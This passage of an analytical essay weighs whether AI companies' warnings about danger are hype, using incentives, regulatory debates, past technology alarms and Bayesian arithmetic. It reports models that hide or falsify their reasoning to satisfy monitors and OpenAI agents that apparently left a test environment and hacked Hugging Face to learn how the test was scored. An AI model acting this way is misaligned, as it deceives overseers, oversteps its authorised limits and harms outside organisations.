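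Anonymous sources are harder to judge. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

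The claim that a company's secret model is too powerful to release would make an excellent advertisement, and on its own it deserves some suspicion. But the sources also described models that hide their reasoning or give a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. They feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several employees thought their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. A marketing department would be unlikely to approve these statements. However, readers cannot check what an unnamed source stands to gain. Some people in the debate also favour a remedy that would suit the companies, which is to keep the strongest models internal and sell access to them through products. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

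### What companies gain by playing down danger

The advertising argument is incomplete because companies also have an incentive to play down danger. Doing so can help them release products sooner, avoid restrictions and reassure customers.

OpenAI's behaviour after the Hugging Face attack shows both the temptation to use danger as marketing and the limits of that temptation. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests, so OpenAI had little choice about whether the story would come out. In its disclosure, the company stressed that the more capable of the two models involved was a research prototype it had never meant to release and had since locked away. If OpenAI had wanted to use the danger as advertising, it would have promoted the technology as coming soon.

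OpenAI's safety policy also requires it to pause development if a model crosses the policy's "critical" threshold. Admitting that a model is dangerous can thus oblige a company to stop work on it. Several outside experts told Fortune that the attack may have crossed that threshold, which OpenAI had not confirmed or denied. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that in July OpenAI divided that team's work among other teams, so no single group could see the whole picture. This weakened the group most associated with decisions to slow development, but in early August OpenAI still slowed its next model after finding critical hacking capabilities.

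The pressure predates these incidents. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He also said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. If he is right, the people in charge of OpenAI's marketing were removing warnings. Axios reports that current and former staff published an open letter that year, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, after a dispute over exit letters that OpenAI required departing employees to sign. Kokotajlo had refused to sign an exit letter, expecting to lose his shares, but OpenAI later dropped the condition.

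Legal risk gives companies another reason to keep quiet. In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. It then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. According to Axios, Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes in how it designs its models. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

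The attack prompted the lawsuit, so the case is mainly a result of the incident and its disclosure. But foreseeability matters in such a case, and a company's published warnings about a danger make it easier for a plaintiff to show that the company foresaw the harm. Warnings in share filings like deCODE's have the opposite effect, so a cautious lawyer would advise a company to tell investors about every conceivable risk and to tell the public as little as possible about particular ones. Specific public admissions are more credible because they go against that advice.

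### Do the warnings shut out rivals?

Safety rules could help large companies because fixed costs take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose a law required every AI developer to spend $100 million a year on tests and audits. That would be 0.2 per cent of OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $200 million. OpenAI could support the law for honest reasons and still benefit if the law forced the start-up to close.

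Some past behaviour looks like an attempt to slow competitors. Elon Musk signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development, and he incorporated his own AI company the same month. Anthropic has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", according to the software developer Simon Willison. Distillation means training a model on the output of a stronger one. A copied model may lack the original's safeguards, so there is a safety argument for the crackdown, but it would also protect Anthropic from cheaper imitations. Anthropic said at the same time that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download.

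The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" is a harder case. It had 1,134 signers at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,300 by later counts. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, found the agreement striking because these companies are bitter rivals.

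However, the signers asked for little. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the request, points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this would prepare the means for a future slowdown without changing the pace now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said that they did not want a pause. An executive could sign without reducing next quarter's revenue. So the letter is good evidence that concern is widespread inside the companies, but weak evidence of how strongly any one signer feels it.

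It also fits the capture argument poorly. The signers proposed no licences, and tools for slowing development everywhere would slow the leading companies as well as those behind them. But all the signers worked for companies already at the frontier, and a slowdown that everyone obeyed would make it harder for a newcomer to overtake those companies.

Sceptics often object that people who really believed AI might be catastrophic would stop building it. The signers cite competition as the reason they don't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each value racing while the other slows at 4, a joint slowdown at 3, a joint race at 2, and slowing while the other races at 1. Racing brings a company 4 instead of 3 if its rival slows, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. Both companies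 therefore race and end up with 2, when they could have had 3.

A company that sincerely feared AI but believed its rivals would build it less safely would keep building and ask the government to regulate every developer. An insincere company that wanted to look responsible while selling more would do the same in public. Warning about AI while building it is therefore little evidence either way, and sceptics are wrong to treat it as proof of bad faith. It doesn't clear the companies, because the belief that rivals would do worse is convenient for them.

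In November 2026, Amodei outlined legislation that would require frontier AI companies to carry out risk assessments, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December.

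Sacks's charge has some merit. Anthropic can afford inspectors, while a well-funded newcomer trying to reach the frontier would have to pay for them before earning much. Amodei also opposes a general pause, so Anthropic could keep selling its models while the rules took effect. He proposed the rules within weeks of the share sale.

The reply is that most of the plan's burden would fall on Anthropic itself. The rules are for frontier companies, so a start-up that builds products on other people's models, or trains modest ones, would be exempt. Lawmakers can also set a threshold, as New York did in a law whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The waiting period would most hold back whichever company had the strongest unreleased model, and Anthropic is one of the likeliest. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's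 earlier call for a slowdown, which rules out a scheme to beat those rivals, though not a scheme by all four to keep a fifth company out.

A better test would be to change the plan and see who still supports it. A company that wanted only to exclude rivals would lose interest if Congress exempted small companies and downloadable models but kept the inspectors and the power to block training. Sacks's position deserves the same scrutiny, since investors in AI companies tend to gain from lighter rules.

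Politicians have their own reasons to choose a side. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development, which he could present as a response to an insider's alarm. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the lawmakers behind three state laws, described reports of AI agents hacking real companies as "a warning shot to us all". Those lawmakers would welcome evidence that their laws were necessary, and Moreno's accusation would appeal to voters who dislike technology companies. All of them were reacting to events and statements that anyone can examine independently.

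### Do the warnings hide present harms?

El Louadi sorts the dangers of AI into two levels. Level 1 contains observable risks, including lost jobs, biased systems and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. Level 2 contains speculative ones, including superintelligent AI that pursues the wrong goals. El Louadi argues that confusing the levels diverts money and policy attention to threats that do not exist yet, lets the dominant companies pose as the only credible guardians of safety, and leads the public to accept present harm as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

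The division is not clean, and critics of hype can engage in criti-hype too. El Louadi's evidence for job losses, the first observable risk on the list, is that AI puts more than 300 million jobs at risk. That is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, and it resembles what AI companies tell employers about replacing workers. Most of the firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect on employment.

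The evidence at the speculative level has also changed since November 2025, when El Louadi's entry for misaligned superintelligence was "none observed". That entry is still literally true, but eight months later OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, pursuing a goal by means nobody had authorised. This was a small, non-fatal example of the kind of failure El Louadi had classed as hypothetical. El Louadi could fairly reply that an attack to get a test's answers is a long way from the end of humanity.

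The distraction argument assumes that attention to one danger reduces attention to another, but there is surprisingly little evidence of this. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's technology podcast. They found 209 conclusions about threats to human survival, 120 about jobs and 98 about AI's effect on human relationships, so the last two topics together slightly outnumbered the first. Showing displacement would require following such counts over time to see whether the smaller topics shrank as the largest one grew.

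One recent example points against the critics' claim that talk of catastrophe hides present harms such as loss of privacy. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation reportedly covers the companies' privacy policies as well as their safety incidents.

Vinsel has since blamed academics for a similar distraction. Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises his 2024 complaint that researchers who denounce the harms of technology often study fashionable new inventions that few people use yet, and neglect the ordinary technologies hurting people now. If he is right, company warnings are not the only reason present harms get too little attention, and discounting those warnings would not bring the attention back.

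### Where the marketing argument applies

| Who is warning | What they could gain by overstating | What they could gain by understating | How far the marketing argument applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of AI companies | Investors, prestige, favourable rules | Faster releases, fewer restrictions and lawsuits | Strongly to vague predictions and to the rules they propose, weakly to admissions of particular failures |
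| Staff who sign a joint letter | A better reputation for their employer | Value of their shares if a slowdown would hurt sales | Partly, because signing is cheap |
| Staff who resign, lose their jobs or criticise their employer | Attention, sympathy | Their salaries and careers | Weakly |
| Academics with no product | Grants, readers, attention | Good relations with companies that fund research | Only where they rely on companies' claims |
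| Politicians | Support for their bills | Support from the industry | To their rhetoric, and hardly at all to the incidents they cite |

Critics who dismiss the warnings also have incentives, since they can sell books and, as Zitron has, attract a following. Luccioni, one of the three researchers who wrote about glosslighting, works for Hugging Face, whose business depends on people freely sharing models that some safety rules might restrict. Her employer's interest is no reason to reject the point about vocabulary, which readers can check against a few headlines. Nor is an AI company's interest a reason to reject its warning when readers can check it.

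The marketing argument is strongest against a statement that flatters the product, concerns the distant future and does the speaker no harm, such as "Our technology may soon be the most powerful force in history, and only careful companies like ours should build it." It is weaker against "Our model got out of its test environment and broke into another company," which has none of these features. Many statements fall in between, and readers then have to look for evidence from someone else, such as METR's review of Anthropic's risk report.

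Knowing the speakers' motives would not settle most of the disagreement. Koçak and colleagues compared Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who considers the fears overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. They agreed about what AI could currently do and that human extinction would be unacceptable, but disagreed about how quickly AI's abilities would grow and whether people could recover from a failure. Meta had a clear interest in LeCun's reassurance, while Yampolskiy had no AI product to promote. Someone who judged by motives alone would therefore side with Yampolskiy, the opposite of what the marketing argument usually recommends, and would still not know whether people could recover from a failure.

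## How past warnings about technology turned out

The record of earlier warnings is a better guide to whether warnings about AI are true than the motives of the people making them. Figures on how often products disappointed their backers help little, because a product can succeed commercially and still hurt people, or fail without harming anyone. Asbestos resisted fire as well as its makers promised, but it killed many of the workers who handled it.

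### Eighty-eight supposed false alarms

The European Environment Agency's 2001 collection of case histories, *Late lessons from early warnings*, covered hazards such as asbestos that governments had been slow to act on. Its editors also asked industry representatives for cases where precautions had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the 2013 second volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases themselves.

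Researchers looking for false alarms searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", followed up references, and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as an overreaction, most of them from a handful of books. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67 per cent confidence that the risk did not exist. Four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

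| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
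| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Hansen and Tickner counted 4 false alarms in 88 cases and concluded that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced. But 4 in 88 is not the share of warnings that turn out to be wrong, because their definition leaves out mistaken warnings that governments ignored. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism, and fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Large studies then found no link. Because no government restricted the vaccine, the case is not one of the four. Not all eleven cases in the same row of the table as MMR were mistaken warnings, because the row also includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many of its users.

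The share of warnings that were wrong depends heavily on how these cases are counted. If we count only the real risks and the genuine false alarms, it is one in eight. If all eleven unregulated alarms were also mistaken, it is 15 of 43, or 35 per cent. If every unsettled case also proves harmless, it is 47 of 75, or 63 per cent.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that even the "real" column is unreliable. Cox was replying to an earlier version of the count, by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, and objected that its criteria could make a nonexistent risk look real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. The 28 "real" risks include the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which the US Food and Drug Administration regards as generally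 safe, so Cox has a point.

The list is also biased in the other direction, because it starts from cases that critics had called false alarms and so omits warnings that nobody disputes any more, such as the one about smoking. It is better evidence of how reliable the critics were than of how reliable warnings are. Even if Cox's objection removed half of the 28 cases, the critics would still have dismissed a real danger 14 times.

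### A list that nobody had chosen for being wrong

The sociologist Allan Mazur avoided part of this problem by using 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had already compiled. Enough time had passed for the evidence on most of them to improve. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings (58 per cent) valid and 13 mistaken.

Mazur found that warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen groups. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared on their own than if the news was already full of other health threats.

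Warnings that journalists or their sources had worked unusually hard to publicise were no more or less likely to be valid than the rest. Heavy publicity therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1, so someone who initially put the chance that a warning was true at 58 per cent should not have changed that estimate after learning that campaigners were pushing it.

Mazur's study is the most direct evidence on whether to discount warnings for hype, but it is limited. He measured publicity, and a warning can get a lot of publicity without going beyond the evidence. With 31 cases, he could have missed a moderate difference. Classifying the cases also takes judgement. For example, *Resources* describes the 1959 alarm over weedkiller on cranberries as false, while Hansen and Tickner call it unsettled.

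Mazur's clues conflict when applied to AI. Many of the warnings come from scientists at established institutions, but they also appear amid constant news of other AI dangers. Neither list has many warnings similar to the one that people could lose control of a machine, so 58 per cent is at most a rough starting point for judging warnings about the largest dangers.

### Harm that came

A warning can be right, it can be wrong, or people can prevent the harm. The outcome can also stay open for decades.

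In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked sharp and glass-like under a microscope. Britain introduced dust controls in asbestos factories in 1931 and banned the material completely in 1999. Asbestos still kills about 5,000 people a year in Britain, because the diseases it causes can take decades to appear.

Because of that delay, a sceptic in 1920 could easily have made the serious mistake of dismissing the warning on the grounds that twenty years had passed with few recorded deaths.

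### A false alarm

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. Some scientists thought that major epidemics came every eleven years, with the next due in 1977, and others thought that deadly strains returned after sixty or seventy years. As far as anyone knew, every new strain had caused a major epidemic.

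President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million of 200 million Americans had received the vaccine when doctors noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease that can cause paralysis. By mid-December there were 107 reported cases, six of them fatal, and the rate was at least five times higher among vaccinated people. Officials suspended the programme, and the virus did not reappear anywhere that winter. Federal and state governments spent at least $124 million on the programme, and the federal government paid another $83 million in compensation.

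The warning was wrong, but Hansen and Tickner doubt that acting on it was an overreaction, given what scientists knew at the time. The 1968 pandemic had killed 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. A vaccination programme costing about $207 million would have been worth the money if there had been about a 5 per cent chance of a similar pandemic and the vaccine had prevented all of the damage.

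The officials can fairly be blamed for how they handled doubts. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. British researchers had also given the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms. A warning can therefore justify a precaution, but not necessarily the most expensive one.

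### Harm that people may have prevented

Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so on 1 January 2000 many computers would have read the date as 1900. Engineers warned that banks would miscalculate interest and that billing systems would fail, and some commentators predicted power cuts and food shortages. Gartner estimated that the world would spend between $300 billion and $600 billion on repairs. When the date changed, there were only scattered faults. In one of the more serious, a British hospital computer gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

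Many people decided that the Y2K warnings had been hype. The Australian economist John Quiggin made a more careful version of this argument by comparing countries. Italy and South Korea had done much less to prepare than the United States or Britain, yet they had few serious problems. Many small businesses and schools had also done little, and they had few serious problems either.

Defenders of the repairs reply that engineers had found and corrected many real faults in testing, and that the countries that spent less also depended less on computers. Much of those countries' software also came from suppliers that had already fixed it.

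The two sides of the Y2K debate disagree less than it seems. Engineers found and repaired faults in banking and billing systems, which prevented some real failures. But the forecasts of widespread breakdown were probably wrong, because even the countries that prepared least did not suffer one. Nobody can say with confidence how much of the spending was necessary.

Bacon is a smaller example with better records. In the late 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which protect cured meat from botulism, can form cancer-causing compounds called nitrosamines. In 1978 American regulators made producers use less nitrite and add a compound related to vitamin C that blocks the reaction, but did not ban nitrites. Within about a year of inspections starting, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of nitrosamines. Two critics later called the affair one of the greatest unfounded health scares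 of recent times.

Preventing disasters makes past warnings look less accurate than they were. Suppose engineers receive ten warnings, six of them true, and fix four of the six problems but ignore the other two. An observer who counts disasters will see two and conclude that 20 per cent of the warnings were true, when 60 per cent were. If the engineers had fixed all six problems, the observer would conclude that every warning was hype.

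Anyone whose prediction failed can claim to have prevented the disaster, so the claim needs evidence, such as faults that engineers found and fixed, near misses, or harm in places that took no precautions.

### Harm that is still possible

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked scientists to pause some experiments that combined genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying toxin genes or genes from cancer viruses might escape and spread. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California the next February and recommended that laboratories use stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as evidence grew that the experiments were safe.

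Since then, nobody has traced an epidemic to an engineered organism, and companies have sold insulin made by engineered bacteria since 1982. The specific fear about ordinary laboratory bacteria now looks largely mistaken. The broader fear, that someone could engineer a dangerous organism, is harder to dismiss because the techniques have become far more powerful. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating bacteria from mirror-image versions of life's molecules because immune systems might fail to recognise them.

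Fifty years without a disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the chance of a disaster were 1 per cent every year, there would still be a 60 per cent chance of having none in fifty years. Hansen and Tickner likewise class genetically modified organisms as unsettled, although their cases concern crops and food more than epidemics.

### Dated warnings about AI

AI warnings are easier to check when they included a date or when someone acted as if the danger were close. The four below are among the best known, so they cannot show how often AI warnings in general come true.

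| Warning | Who made it | When the danger was due | Where the error lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 could automate fake news, impersonation and spam | OpenAI, February 2019 | Soon | Mostly the date, partly the severity |
| AI fakes could disrupt elections | Sam Altman and many others, 2023 and 2024 | 2024 | The size of the danger |
| AI will increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, January 2024 | By January 2026 | No clear error, but AI's share of the increase is unknown |
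| Models like Mythos make large AI-driven attacks more likely | Anthropic, April 2026 | 2026 | Unsettled |

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model, on eight million web pages to predict the next word. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company reported that GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects. OpenAI published only a much smaller version, citing the danger of misuse.

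Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that academics in the field had mostly reacted badly, and that some thought OpenAI was trying to generate media hype. The EFF, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI's release strategy and warned that hinting at dangers without backing them up was risky.

OpenAI then released the model in stages. The first version was 8 per cent of the full size and the next about a quarter, according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI said in its six-month update that it planned to publish the full model within a few months unless its partners' findings or signs of malicious use changed its mind. It released the full model in November 2019, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

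Jack Clark, who helped write OpenAI's 2019 warning and later co-founded Anthropic, reviewed it five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He concluded that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and so far with less effect than the company had feared. He added that the most disruptive use, churning out low-grade text to make money online, had not been on the list.

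Clark identified two causes of the error. OpenAI had imagined what a malicious organisation as skilled as itself would do, but misuse spread only when tools became simple enough for anyone to use. OpenAI had also run an experiment on fake news articles but not on the other dangers, such as impersonation, so outsiders had little reason to trust its reasoning.

OpenAI's precautions do not explain why GPT-2 did so little harm, because other groups soon published models of similar ability. Clark suspects that OpenAI's secrecy encouraged them. No widespread abuse followed, so the critics were right that GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous, though they would have been wrong to conclude that later models would be harmless too.

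The warnings about AI and elections can be checked against what happened, because they were about a specific year. In May 2023, Sam Altman told the US Senate that AI's ability to manipulate and persuade people was a significant concern with an election coming. In January 2024, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation, including AI-generated misinformation, as the most severe global risk of the next two years. That month, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary.

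But few cases as serious followed. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found 27 pieces of AI content that went viral during the British, French and European elections that summer, and no evidence that they changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its services around major elections.

Prevention may explain some of this. American regulators banned AI voices in unsolicited automated calls within weeks of the New Hampshire incident, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the US vote, but anyone could still use other image generators. Narayanan and Kapoor offered a better explanation after examining 78 election deepfakes. Half were not meant to deceive, and people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.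 The forecasters had assumed that a shortage of convincing fakes was holding propagandists back.

Warnings about cyberattacks have held up better. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre handled 204 nationally significant incidents in one year, up from 89 the year before, though nobody has measured how much AI contributed. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations, with AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

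In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix their own security weaknesses first. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available but eventually wanted to offer models of that class with safeguards.

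Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview to security researchers resembled GPT-2's staged release, but the evidence behind it was much stronger. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Simon Willison, who had no part in the decision, judged the restriction justified in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

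When Anthropic expanded the programme, it also predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. American officials judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had caught up by the summer, but that accounts for only one of the many companies predicted.

OpenAI called its models' July break-in at Hugging Face an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). METR later found that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the attack showed that models were getting better at complex, multistep hacking, particularly without the safeguards meant to restrict it.

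The break-in came within four months and confirms the part of Anthropic's warning about capability. But Anthropic was mainly worried about criminals and hostile states, and no human attacker directed these agents. The event fits warnings about loss of control better, although the damage was small.

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Anthropic's. He told Axios that AI safety needed open collaboration and "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Both agree that AI-driven attacks are a danger, but they disagree about whether restricting the strongest models helps defenders or leaves most of them without the tools they need.

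If criminals and states carry out no large attack, sceptics will probably call the Mythos restriction marketing, and Anthropic will probably say that Project Glasswing prevented one. Outsiders could test both claims by finding out how many of the vulnerabilities fixed by the partners an attacker could have used, and whether attackers used the same flaws against organisations outside the programme.

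## How much to lower belief, and how to act on what remains

Past warnings about technology were right often enough, and wrong often enough, that nobody can judge a new one just by knowing that it is a warning. A reader has to combine a starting belief with whatever the speaker's statement adds. Probability theory has a rule for this:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9. The prior odds are the reader's odds before hearing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the reader's odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

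### What a speaker's word is worth

Suppose an AI company warns that its new model could shut down a city's electricity grid without human help. Before the warning, a reader put the chance of this at 10 per cent. If the claim is true, the company will issue the warning 90 per cent of the time. But the warning also makes the model sound powerful, so the company will issue it 60 per cent of the time even if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so the reader's odds rise from 0.111 to 0.167, a probability of about 14 per cent.

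Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such models, 100 could shut down the grid and 900 could not. Companies warn about 90 of the dangerous models and 540 of the others. Of those 630 warnings, 90 are true, or 14 per cent.

Now suppose the warning comes from an engineer who resigns to make it. Many engineers would keep quiet even about a real danger, so this happens only 40 per cent of the time when the claim is true. Few would give up a good job over a false alarm, so it happens 5 per cent of the time when the claim is false. The resignation raises belief from 10 to about 47 per cent. Now suppose that, in place of the company's word, there is a test in which independent specialists try the model on a replica of the grid's controls. If a successful attack is ten times likelier when the claim is true, a success raises belief from 10 to about 53 per cent.

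| Evidence | Chance of it if the claim is true | Chance of it if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company issues a warning | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| An engineer resigns to warn people | 40% | 5% | 8 | 47% |
| The model succeeds in an outside test | 50% | 5% | 10 | 53% |
| A newspaper prints the warning, as it prints all of them | 80% | 80% | 1 | 10% |
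| A company that fears regulators issues a warning | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 5% |

A claim from a biased source should therefore still raise belief, but by less than the same claim from an unbiased one. It should lower belief only if the source is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true, as in the last row. This could happen if a company with a dangerous model kept quiet to avoid an investigation, while a company with a harmless one boasted freely. Such cases may have become more common since governments began to restrict models and sue their developers.

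The percentages are invented. Real ones would require the same four counts that are missing for promoted and unpromoted technologies. But to make even a rough guess, people have to say how they think a speaker would behave if the claim were false, and most arguments about hype are vague on this point.

A speaker's silence can also be informative. The first company stays silent on 10 per cent of dangerous models and 40 per cent of harmless ones, so its silence would lower belief that a model is dangerous from 10 to about 3 per cent. Silence is more informative when it comes from a firm that normally boasts about everything.

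Spending money to back a claim makes it more credible only if the speaker would not have spent it on a false claim. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies' conduct, listed nine things Anthropic had done that fitted poorly with its warnings, including dropping its unilateral commitments to slow down. Dario Amodei replied with a list of safety measures that had cost the company money, including its support for California's AI safety law and its strict safeguards against biological misuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the measures were expensive but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to act. If a company would have had to delay a model anyway, the delay is weak evidence of what it believes.

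Resignations need the same scrutiny. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 and was about to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) warned that humanity might not survive the arrival of AI agents smarter than any person. Benton presumably gave something up by leaving, but people who already fear AI are more likely to join a safety team, and Benton had another job to go to. If these two facts double the chance of such a warning when the claim is false, from 5 to 10 per cent, the likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 4 and belief rises only to 31 per cent, which is still twice the figure for the company's own warning.

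### Four mistakes

People often treat a speaker's motive as a refutation of the claim, an error philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Someone hears the warning about the grid, reflects that the company profits from sounding powerful, and cuts their estimate that the warning is true from 10 to 2 per cent. That would be correct only if the company were more than five times as likely to issue the warning when it is false as when it is true. If the company's word is no evidence either way, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent.

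Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a courtroom example. Mrs Peacock, a witness who is 80 per cent reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. If she is unreliable, the jury has learned nothing from her and he may still be guilty, so the other 20 per cent is not evidence of his innocence.

Discounting twice is harder to notice. A reader might find that 14 per cent of AI companies' past warnings came true, then halve that figure because companies exaggerate. But the 14 per cent already reflects that exaggeration. The reader ends up at 7 per cent, lower than before the company said anything. The same thing happens when someone starts from a low base rate for "overhyped technologies", gives the speaker's word little weight because of hype, and then lowers the result for hype again.

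The opposite mistake is to count repeated claims as independent evidence. If five executives each issue the warning and a reader multiplies by 1.5 each time, the likelihood ratio reaches 7.6 and belief rises to 46 per cent, nearly as high as after the engineer's resignation. If all five are repeating one briefing, belief should stay at 14 per cent. Most real cases fall between these. Before multiplying again, the reader should ask how much more likely the second executive was to speak if the claim is true than if it is false, given that the first had already spoken. Sceptics make this mistake too. Dozens of articles repeated the claim that 95 per cent of companies' AI pilots fail, and all of them relied on one small study.

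Finally, many people discount alarms but accept reassurances. Suppose a company would call its model safe 95 per cent of the time if it were safe and 80 per cent of the time if it were dangerous. A reader who starts with a 10 per cent chance of danger should lower it to about 8.6 per cent after the company calls the model safe. Lowering it to 1 per cent would be justified only if the company were eleven times likelier to call a safe model safe than to call a dangerous one safe. Companies gain from some warnings and from most reassurances, so discounting only the warnings will make people too calm.

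Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) defend treating the two kinds of bias unevenly. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* lists reasons why forecasters might overestimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and puts the reasons they might underestimate it in a footnote. Narayanan and Kapoor find the footnoted reasons less persuasive, and they argue that anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the estimate behind the restriction. That is a reasonable view about who bears the burden of proof before a government acts. But it does not make a catastrophe any less likely, and a reader who wants an accurate estimate has to correct for bias in both directions.

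### Evidence that anyone can check

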